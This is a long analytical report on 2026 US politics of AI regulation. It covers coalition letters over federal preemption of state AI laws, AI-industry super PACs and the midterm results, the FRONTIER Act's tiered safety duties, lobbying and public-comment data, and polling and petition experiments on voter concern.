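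Some objections applied wherever courts might draw the line. Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference said that "leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable", and feared that faulty systems would shut people out of jobs, housing and health care. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham, called the preemption illegitimate "as a democratic matter", arguing that people should be able to respond through their own legislatures as the technology changes. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reported both comments. The January signers had also appealed to democracy, but on behalf of people who have to live under another state's rules.

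The draft drew fewer opponents than earlier proposals had. About twice as many organisations had signed Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), which opposed the attempt to add preemption to the defense bill, and more than 260 state legislators had opposed the original moratorium. The narrower proposal may have alarmed fewer people, or organisers may have had less time to collect signatures against a discussion draft.

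### Who signed what

In September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders, who were working on their own framework. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), called for mandatory safety standards set by the government, not the companies, as well as compulsory independent audits and floor preemption, which would let states go further than Congress.

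The table below sorts the signers of this letter, the January letter, the June letter from Demand Progress and the declaration. The author classified and counted the groups, and another person would classify some of them differently. The declaration's list has more than 200 names, including duplicates and many tiny companies, so the table covers only the first 50. The table omits individuals who signed the declaration or the September letter.

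| Type of group | January letter | Declaration (first 50) | June letter | September letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade associations and AI industry groups | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free-market and small-government groups | 37 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Labor and creative workers | 0 | 3 | 32 | 0 |
| Consumer, technology and democracy groups | 0 | 11 | 25 | 7 |
| Civil rights and economic justice | 0 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
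| Faith, family and child safety | 1 | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| Frontier safety | 0 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| Environment | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Other or unclear | 0 | 13 | 24 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 50 | 138 | 20 |

None of the 43 January signers endorsed the declaration or either of the later letters. If sister organisations, such as Demand Progress Action and the Demand Progress Education Fund, are counted as one, 17 groups on the declaration's whole list also signed the June letter, and 10 also signed the September letter. Eight groups signed both the June and September letters.

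Seven organisations signed the declaration, the June letter and the September letter: the Alliance for Secure AI, Common Cause, Demand Progress, Design It For Us, the Economic Security Project, Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project. None of the seven is a union or a religious or family-policy organisation. The American Federation of Teachers signed the declaration and the June letter, and the Institute for Family Studies signed the declaration and the September letter. The Heritage Foundation signed none of the three.

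The signers' demands differ more than their common hostility to AI companies would suggest.

| Question | January letter | Declaration | June letter | September letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Preempt some of them temporarily | Not mentioned | Federal floor | Federal floor |
| A pause or ban | None | Prohibit superintelligence for now | None | None |
| Checks on models | None beyond existing law | Review before development of highly autonomous systems; tests of chatbots before release | None specified | Mandatory government standards and independent audits |
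| Liability | None | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives | None specified | None specified |
| Content | None | Labels; chatbots must say they are not human | Defends state laws on labels and copied voices | Child-safety rules for chatbots deserve attention later |

These left-right alliances agree on some of the policies they want, although they are often said to agree only on what to oppose. The June and September signers both want floor preemption, in which Congress sets minimum standards and states can go further. In September, the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen also agreed that safety standards should be mandatory and that companies should not write them. Groups that only wanted to block legislation would not have needed to settle either question.

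Most of the evidence for the claim is in what the signers left out. Half of the organisations that signed in September had endorsed the declaration, including its ban on superintelligence, but what they called their "minimum threshold" for a federal law includes neither that ban nor liability. None of the four groups of signers asked for licenses for AI models, the idea that dominated the Senate hearing of May 2023, although the declaration's review before development is close to licensing. On content, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a critic of the GUARD Act, is on none of the four lists.

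The alliance narrowed as its demands became more specific. Bannon, evangelical leaders and three labor organisations endorsed broad principles in March. By September, when the alliance was asking for specific duties in a federal law, it had no unions and only one prominent conservative organisation left, the Institute for Family Studies.

Disagreement is only one possible reason for this. The September letter was about catastrophic risks, which are not a union's main concern, and its organisers may not have asked every group that would have signed. Demand Progress also recruits mainly on the left, which may explain why its June letter has so many unions and so few conservatives. A group that doesn't sign one letter may still work with its signers on another issue. Americans for Prosperity and R Street, which had signed the January letter for preemption, later joined some of its opponents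 in asking for the White House's testing framework.

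## The 2026 elections and the new Congress

Advocacy groups signed letters about AI in 2026, while AI executives and investors spent tens of millions of dollars to influence that year's congressional elections.

### A method from the crypto industry

The method came from the cryptocurrency industry. In the 2024 elections Fairshake, a super PAC funded by crypto companies, spent about $200 million supporting friendly candidates in both parties, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), the industry collects a huge fund, uses it to punish candidates who favor rules it dislikes, and gives money to allies and possible allies in either party. The fund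 can also influence candidates it spends nothing on, if they keep quiet for fear of attack ads.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 and was the first large super PAC focused on AI. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. Each is a network of super PACs with different names, many of which give voters little indication of the connection to AI.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
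|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Josh Vlasto is co-leader | Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican |
| Known donors | Andreessen's investment firm; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir; the investor Ron Conway; the AI company Perplexity | Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million; Anthropic, which gave to the network's nonprofit |
| Some of its super PACs | Think Big, American Mission | Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values |
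| Money raised, by its own account | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Position on state AI laws | One national framework | Keep them unless Congress passes a comprehensive law |

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, on condition that none of it went to elections. Anthropic therefore did not pay directly for candidate advertisements, but its money for public education could let the nonprofit spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Public First Action does not publish its donors, and this gift is known because Anthropic disclosed it. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had also given money.

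The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertisements suggest. Both want to protect children online and accept some rules for AI companies. Carson, who also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, helped fight the 2025 moratorium on state laws, but he calls preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress regulates AI thoroughly. The companies behind the networks, OpenAI and Anthropic, also compete for customers, staff and investors, and in June both were planning to sell shares to the public, as NPR reported in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*.

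A third network, the Guardrails Alliance, had a different constituency. Shaunna Thomas founded it in June 2026, and it describes itself as a group of workers and activists. On 7 October it began a campaign against AI-backed candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). The same day Guardrails Action copied the industry's use of threats. It warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

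### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a 35-year-old member of New York's state assembly who once worked for Palantir, co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is so heavily Democratic that the winner of the primary, held on 23 June 2026, was almost certain to win the seat.

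An early advertisement against Bores argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", as supporters of preemption had argued in Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to Bloomberg figures carried by NDTV Profit. Sledge puts the two networks' total slightly lower, at $21.3 million. You Can Push Back, a separate super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen but focused mainly on AI regulation, spent nearly $2 million more supporting Bores, who lost.

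Leading the Future supports the RAISE Act as signed, but it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. Before signing the act, Governor Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law.

The side that spent about twice as much lost, so this race is poor evidence that money decides primaries. It also does not show that the attacks failed, because nobody can tell how Bores would have done in a crowded field without the roughly $25 million spent campaigning for and against him. Before the vote, NPR's reporters thought the advertisements had mainly made him better known.

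On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had sponsored his own frontier-safety bill, defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. The White House had told Utah's Senate leader in February that Fiefia's bill was "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The Utah district is very different from Manhattan, but Fiefia's win shows that a politician could sponsor such a bill and still win a primary.

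Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in politics and often criticizes it, told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates. That message may have reached candidates' advisers. According to Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'*, Politico reported in September that Democratic consultants were privately urging candidates in close races to avoid talking about AI regulation, for fear of the super PACs. Many candidates may have ignored this advice. By one estimate, AI came up in about 40 percent of congressional races.

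Leading the Future also lost some of its own donors because of the race. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give the same again, but dropped the second donation after OpenAI employees strongly objected. Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said through a spokesman that he would not give again. Bloomberg's reporters thought the network's part in defeating Bores had mobilized AI-safety advocates, which is roughly the response Schattschneider would expect from the losing side.

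### What the November results measure

The general election was on 3 November. Bloomberg counted the congressional candidates each network had backed.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figures |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Share elected | 85 percent | 59 percent |

Two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled at the time, including Republican Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate race in Mississippi. By 1 December every Senate seat and all but three House seats had a winner, so the group's final count should be between 41 and 43.

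Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although his opponents had the higher win rate. Leading the Future also claimed successes. Win rates don't show which side had more influence, mainly because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win without its money. Many of these candidates also had little record on AI.

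Win counts also leave out how much groups spent on each race. Public First spent nearly a quarter of its money on Bores, who counts as one candidate at most. Leading the Future's best-known success is not among its 41 winners because the group was trying to defeat a candidate in that race. According to White's *Election results*, AI and crypto super PACs, counted together, got the result they wanted in 80 of the 88 seats where they had spent money on primaries, but 28 percent of the money had gone to the losing side.

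Both networks had also moved away from close contests by the autumn. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, mostly where the outcome was in doubt, but by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Campaign-finance experts told him the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become, partly because of data centers. That is plausible, but it is also cheaper to influence a seat that one party is sure to win during the primary.

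The national swing to the Democrats also decided many races, regardless of what the AI groups did. The table covers only AI money, and its figures come mainly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | What happened in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | More than $4 million for Darline Graham (Republican) from groups tied to Leading the Future | She lost |
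| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later from the Guardrails Alliance | She lost |
| Florida, 25th District | More than $300,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) in the primary from Leading the Future | He won |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) from Public First; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary from You Can Push Back | Rutinel won |
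| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary from Public First | He lost |
| Michigan, Senate | About $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) from Alliance for a Better Future | He lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) from Alliance for a Better Future | She lost |

In these seven races, a candidate's party predicted the result perfectly, while the AI policy of the candidate's backers was a poor predictor. There were exceptions elsewhere, such as Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska who kept his seat after Public First supported him in his primary. But a network that had backed only Democrats in close races would have done well that year with almost any position on AI.

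South Carolina's race looks the most like a verdict on AI, because Annie Andrews ran on protecting children online and won a state that President Trump had carried by 18 points. Carson took Graham's defeat as proof that "being pro-data center can't help you". But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Building the Future, a new super PAC close to Leading the Future, put most of the money into the race in the last weeks, when Graham already looked to be in trouble. The money may have followed Graham's poor prospects without causing them.

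The elections also divided groups that had signed declarations together. The Institute for Family Studies had joined Public Citizen in asking for mandatory safety standards, but it belongs to Alliance for a Better Future, which spent its money on Republicans. In Kansas, the alliance paid for an advertisement warning that politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI "for their benefit". Party loyalty evidently mattered more than the shared demand when a Senate majority was at stake.

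Crypto spending should be counted separately from AI spending. White's figure of $250 million covers both industries, as does her finding that their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. The two industries spent $74.7 million on the races they lost, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent trying to defeat Sherrod Brown, who won his Senate race in Ohio. The crypto group Fairshake spent $166 million in the 2026 elections, more than the two AI networks combined. Brown's victory may still matter to AI companies, because they borrowed crypto's method, which depends on politicians being afraid of it.

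A winning candidate may still not support what the donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor, who then backed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Public First can point to new members with a record on AI policy, including Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who introduced California's SB 1047. It also spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a co-chair of the House Democratic commission on AI, win a close primary in North Carolina.

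### A Democratic Congress with a Republican president

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will choose the committee chairs, call the hearings and issue subpoenas. To pass most laws, though, they will need the votes of four Republican senators and Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes.

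This favors opponents of a strict AI law, who only have to block it. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded advocates after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

Democrats have not settled who will handle AI, a choice that will affect how members frame AI bills. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined to rule out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one because their committees would lose some jurisdiction. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee on AI.

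Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that more than 50 organisations wrote to Schumer and Jeffries two days after the election. The groups asked them to give the relevant committees to members who favour binding rules, refuse to preempt stronger state laws, and turn down money from industry-backed super PACs such as Leading the Future. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise the letter. Carson leads both that group and Public First, whose donors include the head of Anthropic, so the last requirement depends heavily on which super PACs count as industry-backed.

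Some members of Congress are cooperating across party lines. In November, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members have joined. The caucus plans to help write bills and to assess serious AI incidents for Congress.

The swing changed state governments too. Democrats will hold 30 governorships. They also won attorney general offices in states including Iowa and Kansas, whose Republican attorneys general had sued OpenAI in October. Their successors will have to decide whether to continue those cases.

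### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had meanwhile split their June draft into separate bills. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven of the new bills passed the House Science Committee in July, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules in another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

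The act sorts developers into tiers by the models they train and by their size. A July summary from Trahan's office lists the tiers, and a company in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
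| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; have an outside audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to judge continuously whether the safeguards are good enough |

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. This leaves much to the outside organizations' judgment, because the harms and benefits may be very different in kind. Companies could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

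The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with a right to a hearing and judicial review. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. In June, Howard Lutnick had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline, and this procedure would have given the company a clearer way to contest his action. A later secretary might still avoid the procedure by citing different grounds.

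### From a ceiling to a floor

The most disputed part is section 9(b). The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate how people use AI and set terms for their own purchases. The much broader June draft would have preempted state laws on model development in general.

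A judge might read the word "new" as exempting laws that states have already passed, but the sponsors aimed the clause at such laws, naming California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

The narrower wording won over some critics. The consumer group Public Knowledge now supports the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill had improved but still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. Section 9(b) would bar states from requiring safety plans and incident reports, as Fiefia's Utah bill would have done.

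On 19 November, after the election, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that changes section 9(b) to floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand. She also wants to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. Signers of the June and September letters to Congress had asked for a federal floor, so the change brought her closer to a demand many groups already shared. She has not yet released the bill's full text.

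A federal floor is easier to describe than to apply. Suppose federal law requires an audit every year, while a state requires one only every two years but also lets whistleblowers sue. If judges compare whole laws, they will have to decide whether the weaker audit rule or the stronger whistleblower protection matters more. If they compare single provisions, the state keeps its whistleblower rule and loses its audit rule. Broadband Breakfast raised the question of who would decide what counts as more protective.

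The change also has a political drawback. Obernolte, Trahan's Republican co-author, has not signed on to it, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without him. With the new majority, she may not need him to pass a bill in the House, but she will need Republicans in the Senate. Steve Scalise told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Her allies' preferred version may therefore be the least likely to become law.

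### The governors and the industry reply

The National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, took a position between the two versions. On 22 November it asked Congress for a national AI framework that would leave states free to protect consumers, workers and children. Under the proposal, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, Washington would oversee national and international risks, and states would govern the use of AI in areas they already regulate.

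This division rules out the broad moratorium of 2025 but does not necessarily require Trahan's floor. Catastrophic risks from frontier models are probably the clearest example of a national risk, and the July version of section 9(b) would have reserved them for Congress. A governor could support either version without contradicting the association's position.

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, gave the industry's reply at a panel on 1 December. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective," he said, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He wants a consistent national standard, which a floor does not guarantee because each state could still add its own rules. He cited online-safety laws that make companies check users' ages while restricting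 the personal information they may keep to do so. He argued that such conflicts are especially expensive for small businesses.

Schruers is right that conflicting duties are worse than strict ones, because a company may be unable to comply with two that conflict. But his examples do not fit the FRONTIER Act well. It covers only developers that train enormous models, and most of those developers are large. Even the July version did not override state laws on children.

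His association also estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate rests on the economist's own assumptions about how far state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. He published it in November 2025, before the FRONTIER Act existed, so it cannot show what either version of section 9(b) would save.

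Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC, who was on the same panel, thought Congress could provide consistency by matching the strongest state protections. If the federal rules were strong enough, states would have less reason to add to them, and courts could settle direct conflicts as they usually do. Companies might then get something close to a single standard, though a stricter one than most of them want.

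Fiefia, the third panelist, wanted the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed broad preemption. He objected to the June draft's proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that this Congress does not pass expires in early January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Butler did not expect an AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive one would pass in that time. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah in the coming session.

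## Whether more participants meant more influence

By early December 2026, neither the AI companies nor their critics had won the general federal AI law they wanted, although far more people were lobbying on AI than four years earlier.

### What the lobbying figures count

In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the lobbying reports filed with the House of Representatives for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centers.

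| | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | Rise from 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who lobbied on AI | 1,332 | 2,210 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Pairings of a lobbyist with a client | 1,672 | 3,555 | 6,110 | 265% |
| Clients | 304 | 594 | 1,024 | 237% |
| People who lobbied on data centers | 68 | 74 | 406 | 497% |

A lobbyist who works for five clients counts once in the first row and five times in the second. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore 2026) reported the 6,110 pairings as 6,110 lobbyists, which greatly overstates the number of people involved. Pairings rose faster than the number of lobbyists because the average AI lobbyist went from about 1.3 clients to 1.7. The data-center figure depends on the starting year. Nearly all the growth came after 2023, and the rise since that year is 449 percent.

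Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the 2025 pairings and for 91 of the 100 clients with the most AI lobbyists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for the other 1,094 pairings, about two thirds as many as all clients had in 2022.

Corporate clients do not necessarily side with the AI companies. Software firms made up less than a third of the corporate pairings, and the rest included hospitals, retailers and drug companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Another music group, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, paid registered lobbyists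 more than Apple or Anthropic did.

Lobbying firms file a quarterly report for each client, listing the lobbyists, the fee, the issues, and the chambers or agencies they contacted. They do not have to say what the client wanted, which officials they met, or how much of the fee went to each issue. Bloomberg Government's total of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025 therefore includes money for other subjects. It also leaves out what companies spent on their own staff lobbyists.

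Many participants never appear in these reports. Federal law exempts churches, state officials acting in their official roles, and testimony at hearings. The attorneys general and governors who fought the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws are missing, as are the radio listeners who called their senators. Some of the industry's work is missing too. Bloomberg Government found a defense company that pays a lobbying firm for advice on AI messaging, which the firm does not have to disclose. The law also doesn't count talks over the rules of PJM, the large eastern electricity market, as lobbying, and Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a former head of the federal energy regulator represents data-center companies in those talks.

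Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, which signed both of the 2026 letters against overriding state AI laws. Anyone can check their counts against public records, but the counts are not enough to support their conclusion that lobbyists have "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." AI lobbying reached a record in 2025, the same year that the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft wanted. That April, Congress also gave final approval to the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Nvidia had only 28 AI lobbyists, the same number as Walmart, when its chief executive persuaded President Trump to let it sell chips to China.

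### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

In public comments, unlike in lobbying reports, writers state what they want. In February 2025 the White House science office asked what its AI Action Plan should contain, and 10,068 people and organisations replied within about five weeks.

In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a Google language model to sort all the replies by type of author and by outlook, and read 45 of them closely. In an initial test, Google's model and one from OpenAI agreed about 99 percent of the time on the type of author and about 85 percent on outlook. Two models can make the same mistake, so this agreement does not show the labels were right. The researchers corrected some errors by hand.

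The study excluded 485 comments as off-topic, vague or unserious. These included a plea for data centers in Utah and a comment calling AI a scam, so blunt opinions both for and against AI were left out. The remaining 9,583 included 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 (97 percent) from what the study calls civil society. That category covers nearly everyone else, including private citizens, universities and civil-rights groups, but also trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo.

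The technology companies disagreed about how much government they wanted:

- **OpenAI, Meta and Amazon** put speed and competition first and warned against too many rules.
- **Microsoft and IBM** argued that customers would not adopt AI they did not trust, and favored voluntary standards.
- **Venture capital firms** wanted the least regulation. One of them, True Ventures, called mandatory impact assessments a "gut punch to startups".
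- **Anthropic** asked for compulsory tests of models that might threaten national security, and for tighter export controls.

They also split over open models, which IBM and Meta promoted and Anthropic wanted to restrict in some cases. But many of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investors, asked Washington to override state AI laws.

The other commenters were at least as divided. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable audits for bias. The Electronic Frontier Foundation concentrated on government purchases of AI and wanted agencies to hear from the public before buying. University associations asked for closer research ties with industry, while Johnson & Johnson, like Microsoft, preferred voluntary standards. Another 463 comments offered few detailed proposals but were strongly hostile to AI, often because the writers thought developers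 had stolen creative work.

The comments cannot be a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, as Carvão and colleagues call them, because people chose whether to write. Their description of civil society as concerned mainly with fairness and accountability is also based largely on the organisations whose comments they read closely, which did not include most of the 9,318 commenters.

The finished plan came out in July 2025 and proposed withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI rules. That was a mild version of what many companies had asked for, although they had written a tiny share of the comments. This does not prove that the companies persuaded anyone, because they may have been asking for what the White House already wanted. In January, before the comment period began, Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to AI.

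### Who prevailed in five decisions

Counts of lobbyists or comments cannot show who got their way. For that it helps to compare particular decisions.

| Decision | Venue | Who wanted it | Who wanted something else | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export rule, October 2022 | White House and Commerce Department | Security specialists | Nvidia and makers of chip equipment | The specialists won; equipment makers kept some Chinese business |
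| Vote to delete the moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Senate | State officials, parents, performers, unions, frontier-safety groups and populist conservatives | Large technology companies and free-market groups | The moratorium's opponents won |
| Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws, December 2025 | President | Supporters of preemption | Many of the groups that had defeated the moratorium | Supporters got the order, which cannot itself cancel a state law |
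| Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China, December 2025 | President and Commerce Department | Nvidia | Security specialists and members of both parties in Congress | Nvidia won, but later stopped selling the chip there |
| Illinois SB 315, on frontier safety | State legislature | Supporters of state rules for the most capable models | Supporters of preemption | Illinois joined California and New York; Congress could still override all three |

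A small group with access to the president or his staff won each of the three executive decisions, though it was not always the same group. Security specialists beat Nvidia in 2022 and lost to it in 2025, when different people held the relevant offices. The broader alliances did better in legislatures, where a group can approach another member if one ignores it.

Five prominent cases are too few to establish a rule, and there are exceptions. The House passed the moratorium before the Senate deleted it, and Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. The newcomers also seem to have influenced Executive Order 14365, even though they lost that decision, since the federal law it called for was to spare state rules on child safety.

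Being on the winning side is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Over 130 organisations opposed the moratorium, but only a few senators were undecided near the end, most importantly Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She had strong reasons to listen to musicians and child-safety groups, so they probably mattered more than a church or a union that she had no particular reason to listen to. Credit for Illinois SB 315 is even harder to assign, because legislators there could draw on laws that California and New York had already passed.

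### How much voters care

Campaigners on AI often appeal to public opinion, and polls can make the public look either nearly unanimous or barely interested.

People give emphatic answers to questions about AI alone. Moore cites a Gallup poll of more than 3,100 adults in which 97 percent supported regulating AI, a level of support that hardly anything else in American politics gets. Support is this high partly because respondents give up nothing by saying yes and "regulating" can mean anything from a warning label to a ban.

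AI seems much less important to people when they compare it with other problems. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States, respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*).

The 2026 exit polls show the same difference. More than half of voters said AI data centers were a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed building them in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Voters could name many major factors, but when pollsters asked them to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). In *Did Voters Care About Democracy?*, Nazworth (2026) puts these at 39 and 33 percent, which leaves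 at most 28 percent for everything else on the list, and warns that early exit polls tend to be less accurate than later ones.

Both kinds of question are valid. A forced choice shows what people rank first, but it doesn't show a concern that nearly everyone ranks third. Objections to data centers may also have counted as concern about the economy, because many people who object to them are worried about their electricity bills.

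Some voters decided directly on data centers. Most local ballot measures to restrict them passed in November, as even the free-market Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) acknowledges. It adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. These votes are better evidence than a poll because they had consequences, but someone who votes against a data center may have no opinion on preemption or model audits.

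### An experiment with petitions

If many people are worried about AI but few consider it their top priority, a campaign might be able to turn that worry into action. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

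Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read a different statement by a fictitious politician about the effects of AI and automation on the economy. The politician promised new jobs in the optimistic statement, warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one. The fourth group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene, which policies they preferred, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

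In the group that read nothing, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each statement changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

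Battiston and colleagues found that optimistic and balanced messages about AI made some people less likely to mobilize, mainly those without a settled view, but the pessimistic message did not. This finding is narrower than their conclusion that politicizing AI makes people less likely to mobilize. Groups that want limits on AI mostly use pessimistic messages, but the result should disappoint them too, because the pessimistic message made people want government action without making them more willing to sign something.

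About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign, but only around 3 percent did so when given a link at the end of the survey. The researchers could not tell which statement the signers had read. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effect on policy preferences had disappeared.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its fieldwork is old for this subject. It took place around the time Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, and before data centers became a national issue. The statements were about jobs and the economy, so they cannot show how people respond to a story about a child or a data center proposed nearby.

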